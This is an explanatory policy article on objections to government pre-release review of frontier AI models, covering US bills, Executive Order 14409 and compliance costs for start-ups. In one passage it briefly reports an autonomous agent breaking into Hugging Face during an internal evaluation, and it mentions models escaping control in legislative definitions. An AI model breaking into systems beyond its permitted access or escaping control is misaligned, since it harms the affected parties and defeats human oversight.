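# Objections to Government Review of AI Models Before Release: Regulatory Burden and Existing Law

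## What pre-release review is and what has been proposed

Pre-release review is the examination of an AI model by or for a government before the developer releases it. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Legislators who favour review want officials to find out, while they can still act, whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. Some would also let officials stop the release. Critics reply that review would burden new firms, delay useful products and enlarge the bureaucracy, and that existing law already covers the harms. In the United States the argument stayed fairly abstract until 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the subject and members of Congress wrote several competing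 bills.

Pre-release review is an ex ante rule, meaning that it applies before a product or activity reaches the public. The driving test is another example, since nobody may drive alone until an examiner has passed them. An ex post rule applies after harm or misconduct, as when a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has to pay a fine and damages. The test takes time and money from every learner, including the many who would never have hurt anyone. Fines and damages spare careful drivers that burden, but they come after the cyclist has been hurt, and they deter only drivers who expect to be caught and to pay. Road law uses both kinds of rule, while American technology law has relied heavily on ex post rules. Pre-release review would move regulation of the most capable AI models partway toward the ex ante approach.

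### Forms of review, from weakest to strongest

How far depends on the form of review, which varies widely. A useful way to compare forms is by what happens to a finished model if officials do nothing.

Under voluntary testing, a developer does not need government approval to release a model. It lets a government body try the model beforehand, on terms the developer has agreed to and can walk away from. In the United States that body is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) records that it has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after public release.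 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other frontier companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind.

Under mandatory disclosure, a developer must publish an account of what its model can do, which risks it looked for and what precautions it took, but no outsider needs access to the model. Several states already have such laws. *United States*, a survey by the lawyer Tam from late November 2026, lists California's law, which has been in force since January and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

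A third-party audit is done by an organization that is neither the developer nor the government. The auditor may check whether the company followed its own safety plan (a compliance audit) or whether the plan was good enough (an adequacy assessment). Adequacy is much harder to judge because the auditor needs its own standard for how much risk is tolerable.

Under mandatory government review, a developer must submit its model to an agency and wait, so most of the burden depends on how long the review takes. Some proposals include deemed approval, a rule that lets a release go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. This should appeal to critics of bureaucracy because an understaffed agency can't hold up a release past the deadline, but it also means that an overloaded agency lets models through unexamined.

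A power to block lets officials stop a model, but they have to act first and give reasons. If they do nothing, the release proceeds. This power can exist without any routine review, and it can also apply to models already on the market.

Under full licensing, or pre-approval, a developer cannot release a model until officials give permission. American drug regulation works roughly this way, which is why comparisons with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recur throughout the debate. Many objections to "review" are really objections to licensing, and they are much weaker against a system in which developers may release a model unless officials object.

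### How the dispute arose

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. California made the first serious attempt at a statute the next year. Senate Bill 1047 would have required risk assessments, safeguards and third-party audits before release, prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but conceded much of its sponsors' case. In a message quoted by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he wrote that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

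In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in Congress, which would make federal testing a condition of release. The bill ran counter to the views of the White House, which was warning about heavy regulation and competition with China.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in the spring of 2026, changed that mood. Its cyber capabilities were strong enough that the administration called in technology companies to discuss it and similar models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the Mythos announcement moved her to back a federal bill, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. In early May, the *New York Times* and *Politico* reported that the White House was considering an executive order that would require government testing and approval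 before release. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's senior economic advisers, then described on Fox Business a process in which models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug." A May article on the website of Encode, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, recounts the minor panic that followed in technology-policy circles and quotes a White House official who dismissed all talk of an order as speculation.

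The order that Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, contained no such requirement, but the debate continued. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later members of the House introduced two bills on frontier AI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival laboratories agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that Trump responded by calling talk of an AI takeover a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush.

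### What the order and the main bills provide

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with one danger, cyberattack. Agencies are to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select trusted partners for early access. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and public release comes after that.

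Opponents of licensing wanted section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what that section authorizes. It leaves other federal powers unchanged, and officials did restrict particular models that summer. The order also provides for enforcement after the fact. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes.

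The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme could fail because major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review window may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is far stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to start a testing programme. The tests would include attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that are at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would ban them from releasing a covered model without complying, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban would include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can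 download and run. As the article describes it, a poor test result would not trigger the ban, so the bill falls short of licensing. However, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing procedures, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, falls in the middle of the range of proposals. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it and again before releasing a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or assist with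 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, with a single 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA finishes on time, release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If it does not, the developer could release the model anyway, an arrangement known as deemed approval.

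The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, sets no review period. As introduced, it places more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest must also retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a government licence, which continually judges whether their precautions are adequate. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. There is no agreed method for estimating either the benefits or the risk of a new model, so the verdicts would depend a good deal on who holds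 the verifiers' licences.

The act's blocking power is separate from these routine duties. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or grave crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model on imminent-catastrophe grounds by any other route.

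Anthropic's own draft bill closely resembles the FRONTIER Act, with the same figures of 72 hours, 50 people and $1 billion, but it lets a court decide whether to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that only the Commerce Department could ask for this, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft also lists fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

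| Measure | Who is covered | Who reviews | For how long | Who can block | Recourse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer models with advanced cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, with the NSA director designating covered models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nobody, under the order | Developer may decline; the order creates no enforceable rights | Federal Register |
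| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | No fixed period reported | Automatic ban on release for developers that do not comply | None reported | Biometric Update |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA in effect, through recommendations that the developer must carry out | Release allowed if the review misses its deadline | MeriTalk |
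| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Private auditors and, for the very largest developers, licensed verifiers | Continuing; no waiting period before release | Secretary of Commerce: 45 days provisionally, 90 days by final order, renewable on a fresh finding | Expedited hearing with the burden on the Secretary, then the federal courts in D.C. | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
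| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews; no fixed period reported | A federal judge in D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | The developer answers in court before any halt | Baker Botts |

The table's column on blocking shows that these measures differ widely. Only the American AI Security Act makes a developer wait for officials to finish their review, and it caps the wait at about two months. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft do not delay ordinary releases, but they give the government powers to use in an emergency. The objection that review causes delay therefore has little force against these two. The objection to official discretion applies to the FRONTIER Act at least as much as to the others,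 because a single cabinet officer could halt a company's main product for 45 days on a preliminary determination.

### Where the measures stood in December 2026

Voters elected Democratic majorities to both houses on November 3, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. None of the federal bills had become law by the end of November, and any that are not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

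Executive Order 14409 remains in force, and the voluntary framework for cybersecurity evaluations is in place. The administration has also made further demands on developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on December 4, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

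The American AI Security Act was formally introduced on November 10 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, but it and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have only a few weeks left to advance. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill in September as pending in House Energy and Commerce. Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. The July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. On November 19 Trahan, who wrote the bill with Obernolte, published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by early December.

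Anthropic's draft bill was still private when Baker Botts described it in early November. On November 30 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. It includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent safety testing backed by government authority to block a model. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The draft bill let the government act only in emergencies and through a court, and this is the difference from the outline that matters most to critics.

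Members of Congress were also proposing pre-release review. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in the week of December 4, is a full licensing bill that would require officials to approve an advanced model before its release. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, although the administration's June order disclaimed licensing. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, not yet a bill, goes furthest. AI companies would need a public charter to operate, as national banks do, and high-risk systems would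 need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

In September, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill that would include a duty of care for developers, a government power to block unsafe models and a right to challenge a block in federal court. They had not settled how far the blocking power would extend (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The fifty-six Democratic senators are four short of the sixty votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so passing any of these proposals in 2027 would probably require Republican votes as well as the president's signature, which favours the milder designs.

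### Who holds which position

The most frequently named critics come from think tanks, and their objections differ. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that rules that presume danger before anyone has shown it hold back innovation and keep useful products from the people who would benefit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, holds that America's success in computing rests on a regime that responds to harm after it occurs. He also warns that control over model releases could become prior restraint, a government bar on expression before publication, which US courts rarely allow. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission now at the Abundance Institute, says that approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory test reveals only a limited amount about a technology that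 people will use in countless settings.

In a draft statute written during the fight over state laws, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that a patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models burdens startups and open-source communities in particular. He would keep consumer protection, civil rights, contract and criminal law in force, which puts the argument from existing law into statutory form. A reader could accept his objection to fifty state regulators and still want a single federal one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, a critic of review, asks Congress for a statute because the alternative is officials restricting models without one.

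Various critics raise two further objections. The first is that new firms would struggle to pay for compliance that the largest developers can afford. The second is that an office set up to examine a few dangerous models would find reasons to examine many more.

Safety proponents, on the other side, favour binding safety duties on frontier developers. Gottheimer contends that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on private verifiers. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte presents that bill as a way to concentrate oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Hawley and Blumenthal want government testing so that Congress and the public learn about the risks from someone other than the companies. Senator Bernie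 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider all of these proposals too weak and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Some of the strongest doubts about a government veto come from people who take the dangers seriously. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the May article on Encode's website that many of the most worrying risks arise from how companies use frontier models internally. She argued that extra barriers to release would not address those risks and would lengthen the time in which a company has a powerful model that outside experts cannot examine. She would rather give agencies early access and an advisory role, and thought the government's cybersecurity agency should have had Mythos early so that it could prepare the operators of critical infrastructure. Her objection applies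 most strongly to schemes that cover only release, like the American AI Security Act. It has less force against the SAFE AI Act draft, which puts testing before internal use, or the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which can apply to models that are never released.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's own general counsel, shares part of Chilson's worry. Calvin says that developers need to keep monitoring and changing a model after release, and that official approval might make people less watchful. Chilson welcomed CAISI's voluntary agreements, arguing that the government knows things about foreign adversaries and its own systems that companies do not. Toner and Chilson would both let officials examine a model before its public release, but they disagree with Gottheimer and Schiff about whether the developer may refuse and what officials may do if they dislike what they find.

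## How compliance costs fall on new and small firms

Out of Control's newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Hassett's remark about drug-style approval. It argues that big companies can hire lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. It predicts less investment in small AI firms and fewer new ones.

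The argument depends on fixed costs, which do not grow with sales. An examiner testing whether a model could help design a pathogen runs much the same tests whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. If a review costs F and a firm's yearly revenue is R, the burden is F/R, which shrinks as the firm grows. A new firm enters the market only if it expects its profit before paying for the review to exceed F. An established firm has little reason to raise its prices because of F, since serving one more customer doesn't add to it. The damage would therefore be mostly start-ups that never open, which are hard to count.

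A hypothetical $2 million review would cost 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, 0.4% for one with $500 million and 20% for one with $10 million. If the smallest company expected to make $1.5 million from its model before paying for a review, the requirement would turn that profit into a $500,000 loss and keep the company out of the market. If developers with less than $500 million in revenue were exempt, the smallest company would pay nothing, and no company still covered would pay more than 0.4% of its revenue. A founder would still need to allow for the chance of growing past the threshold, but even a one-in-ten chance would add only $200,000 to the expected cost, and the company would pay only after its revenue reached $500 million.

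In practice, the cost of review would vary between firms. A large developer releases more models and more versions of them, so it would pay for more reviews. Revenue is also a poor guide to what an AI company can afford, because some laboratories raise large sums from investors before they sell much. For these laboratories, it is more useful to compare the cost of review with the cost of training. Most American laws and bills in this area apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of that size costs around $100 million, so a $2 million review would add about 2%.

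### What a developer would have to pay for

Nobody knows whether $2 million is the right order of magnitude, because the price depends on how deeply the reviewers look. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who support thorough reviews, give the fullest description of one in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to interview staff and to see a model's internals, its training process, the company's governance records, and records of how it allocates computing power. The company would have to provide this access without exposing its trade secrets, for instance by letting a few auditors work on its premises under strict confidentiality agreements. It would also need engineers to run tests and answer the auditors' questions. The cost would recur, because under the proposal findings would lapse when the model changed enough to undermine them.

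Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet technically feasible. A bill that only requires an "adequate" examination could therefore impose very different costs on a developer, depending on which level officials have in mind.

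Developers also have to pay for paperwork and legal advice. Under California's law, large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten categories, update it every year and send the state a confidential risk summary every three months, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Company lawyers also have to interpret terms the law does not define. For example, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company "discovers" it. Illinois also requires a yearly disclosure statement with a fee. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have required audits of large developers twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A developer under mandatory review would also lose sales while it waited for the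 result.

The cost of a rule includes only the extra work it requires. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies already produce, for their own use, much of the information a disclosure law would demand, so sharing it costs them considerably less than producing it from scratch. This is a good answer to the objection about burden for OpenAI or Google, which test their models anyway, but a weaker one for a start-up with twelve employees and no safety team, which would have to set up from scratch the testing its larger rivals already do.

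### The estimates from Europe, and the missing ones from America

The same point was central to a dispute over the European Union's AI Act, which produced the best-known cost figures. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with Castro's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, enough to cut its profit by 40%.

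Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected to how the critics had used it. The study put compliance at up to 17% of a system's development cost. CEPS replied that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority of all AI, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Much of the €400,000 went to setting up a quality management system, which many companies have for other reasons.

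CEPS was right about the total, because applying 17% to all AI spending includes systems the Act does not regulate. Its correction is less reassuring for new firms. A start-up typically has no quality management system or compliance records, so the upper cost figures are the most likely to apply to it.

Later papers have repeated these figures without their original conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an overhead of as much as 17% on the development of affected systems and a cost of up to €400,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which attributes the 17% to Laurer and colleagues at CEPS, presents it as a share of the total expense of "an AI system", without mentioning high risk. Neither figure is much help in estimating the cost of pre-release review for frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no special tier for the most powerful general-purpose models; legislators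 added one later in the negotiations. The 17% was also calculated for a modelled system that cost about €170,000 to build. Applying it to a $100 million training run would give a cost of $17 million, but there is no reason to think that review costs rise in proportion to training costs.

Even disputed cost estimates are hard to find for the American measures. Several detailed guides to the June draft, including Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe its duties but don't estimate the cost of compliance. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates what a federal mandate would cost private firms after a committee approves the bill, but the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September.

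Safety proponents are no more precise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asserts that compliance costs would be "a small fraction" of the cost of developing a frontier model, but he doesn't calculate the fraction. A rough check suggests that this is probably true for the leading developers, but less clearly so for a firm that has only just reached the regulatory threshold. If a developer needs twenty extra specialists at $500,000 each, compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run and 10% of the cost of a $100 million one. For a company with $500 million in sales, it is 2% of revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

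### The start-ups against SB 1047

In 2024, start-ups opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have exempted nearly all of them. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, repeatedly pointed out that start-ups do not spend that much on a model. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organized a protest letter from more than a hundred of them, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill.

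Start-ups worried more about losing access to other companies' models than about filing reports. Many build on a larger company's open-weight models, and they argued that the larger company would stop releasing weights if the law held it responsible for what others later did with its model. They also feared liability for their own fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. Wiener's amendments in August 2024 addressed the fine-tuning concern by making a firm responsible for a fine-tuned model only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The worry about open-weight releases remained, and no size threshold could have removed it, because the companies deciding whether to release weights would be large.

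Newsom then vetoed the bill for nearly the opposite reason. In his veto message, he objected to the threshold Wiener had offered to protect start-ups, because it limited the bill to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom also commissioned an expert report, whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had spoken out against SB 1047. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that legislators keep the ability to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. California's 2025 law, SB 53, followed three months later with a different structure. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on it and notify the state of serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million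 in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and file the quarterly summaries.

New York and Illinois copied this two-tier design, and the opposition shrank. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois law, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. In *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point. This is some evidence that a revenue test greatly reduces opposition based on the burden on start-ups. But disclosure also costs companies far less than a government examination, and those that accept disclosure may still oppose examination. California also still has to decide which companies to cover, according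 to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the state's law.

### What happened to new firms under European privacy law

California's law is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on new firms. The best evidence on whether digital regulation keeps firms out of a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, document what they do with it, and let people see and delete it.

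In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and they find that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

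The harm from deterring new apps depends on whether those apps would have been any good. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that entry fell by 47% and that the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. If the law had deterred only hopeless projects, the second figure would have been close to zero. The summary also mentions a survey of 650 German app developers, which found that the law had made their work slower and more expensive. The weakness of the entry findings is that there was no large group of unaffected apps for comparison, because developers all over the world had to comply if they served Europeans. The result therefore relies heavily on the timing of the fall.

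In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, in Europe with that in the United States and the rest of the world before and after the law. Both the number of deals and the amounts raised fell in Europe relative to elsewhere. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that depend on data and those that sell to consumers. Most of the decline came after May 2018, when companies had to comply, and little of it followed the law's enactment in 2016. That timing makes it more likely that the law was the cause.

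The size of the fall in technology venture investment after GDPR is less certain than its direction. An early announcement on PR Newswire reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. When the journal version appeared, the trade publication AdExchanger reported a 36% drop in investment relative to American and other start-ups. In the 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, the group behind the early announcement. That support is a reason to examine the method carefully, but it does not refute the findings.

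If investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, this method exaggerates the total loss, because it counts both the fall in Europe and the rise in America. A later paper supports the idea that location mattered. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, find that American investors became less likely to lead a financing round or to fund one alone in Europe after the law. Lead investors in completed deals were also closer to the companies they backed. European founders who lose funding are worse off even if the money goes to American start-ups instead.

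The GDPR is an imperfect guide to how model review would affect small firms. It applied to almost any business that handled personal data, including a two-person app studio, and gave small firms little relief. Model review under the main American proposals would reach a few dozen companies at most. The GDPR also limited what companies could do with data, and many free apps depended on advertising based on that data, so some would have closed even if compliance had cost nothing. On the other hand, the GDPR lets a company launch a product without asking permission first, so a firm subject to mandatory review could face a heavier burden than any app developer did.

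The studies suggest that costly rules can sharply reduce market entry when they apply to small firms, and that the loss includes products people would have wanted. Whether a review regime would have the same effect depends almost entirely on whether it applies to small firms.

### Where the measures draw the line

Safety proponents say that the costs of review would not fall on new and small firms. Belfield argues that regulating frontier training means regulating the largest technology companies and their partner laboratories, because no start-up, university or open-source group could raise the money for it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes full approval for frontier models, adds that covering few firms also helps those firms, because officials with fewer reviews can finish each one faster. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar argument for requiring developers to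 submit a structured case that their model is safe enough, but notes that experts disagree about the risks and that the cost per developer would be higher than under lighter rules.

Legislators can measure size by the computing power used to train a model, by a company's spending or by its revenue. Legislation combines these criteria in different ways.

| Measure | Computing power in training | Spending | Revenue | Source |
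|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | None | None | Mondaq |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million to train the model | None | Bill text |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Mondaq |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Future of Privacy Forum |
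| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | Mondaq |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | 10²⁶ operations | None | Over $50 million for any duties; higher for the heavier ones | Future of Privacy Forum |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties for higher AI spending | Heavier duties for higher revenue | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
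| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | None | None | Biometric Update |
| American AI Security Act | Left to Commerce Department rules | Left to rules | Left to rules | MeriTalk |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; the NSA director decides by cyber capability | None | None | Mondaq |
| Anthropic's proposals | 10²⁵ operations in the draft bill, according to David Sacks | Over $1 billion a year on AI research, in the June framework | Over $500 million a year from AI, in the June framework | 24/7 Wall St.; Baker Botts |

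The differences matter most for a company with a lot of funding and little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $300 million, spends $100 million of it on a training run above 10²⁶ operations and sells almost nothing. In California it would have to report on its model and give notice of any serious incident. The June federal draft would not have covered it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it would go through the same federal testing as Google, and the bill's fine of at least $1 million a day would bankrupt it within months but would be minor for Google. The fixed-cost objection is strongest against a bill like this one, which decides which companies to cover by computing power alone.

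This objection is hard to assess for the American AI Security Act because the bill leaves the definition of a covered model to later rules. Founders and investors would have to guess whether the NSA's one or two months of review will apply to them, and that uncertainty is itself a burden.

### Where the exemption could fail

A company that grows past the threshold has to start complying all at once, and it could struggle to find an auditor. Money is unlikely to be the problem, since even the $10 million programme imagined above would cost only 2% of $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues regard the supply of auditors as one of the main obstacles to their own plan and want it to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. If qualified firms are scarce, they will serve established developers with standing contracts first, and a newcomer could wait months for an audit. A grace period for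 companies that have just crossed the threshold would ease this at little risk, provided it did not cover the most dangerous capabilities.

Far more start-ups build on other companies' models than train their own. Someone who sells legal software built on Claude has no duties under the frontier laws, because Anthropic trained the model. Some of the burden may still reach these start-ups. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the state's law will change contracts between developers and their customers, and Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* advises organizations of every size that use AI models to prepare records fit for an audit. Both are client guidance on complying with new laws, so they may overstate the work involved. Developers seem less likely to raise prices, because a fixed compliance cost does not make an extra customer more expensive to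 serve. A delayed model release would affect these start-ups more, because their own products may have to wait for the new version.

Regulating how people use AI models, the usual alternative to regulating the models themselves, could be worse for new and small firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying heavily on advance risk assessments by businesses that deploy AI would spread the burden to companies throughout the economy. The €400,000 estimate in Europe was for this kind of rule. A critic who wants to protect small firms has some reason to prefer duties on a few model developers, if those are the only two options.

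When a small firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, its own contribution may be a thousandth of that. If the law attributes the original training to whoever fine-tunes the model, a graduate student with a rented computer could count as a frontier developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds* considers a threshold of 15% of the original computing power, which for a model of this size would mean more than $15 million of fine-tuning and would exempt individuals, research centres and small organizations. This would protect people who adapt open models but do little for a developer who wants to release one, since the examination that Brundage and colleagues describe depends on watching the system after release, and nobody can watch every copy that people run on their own machines.

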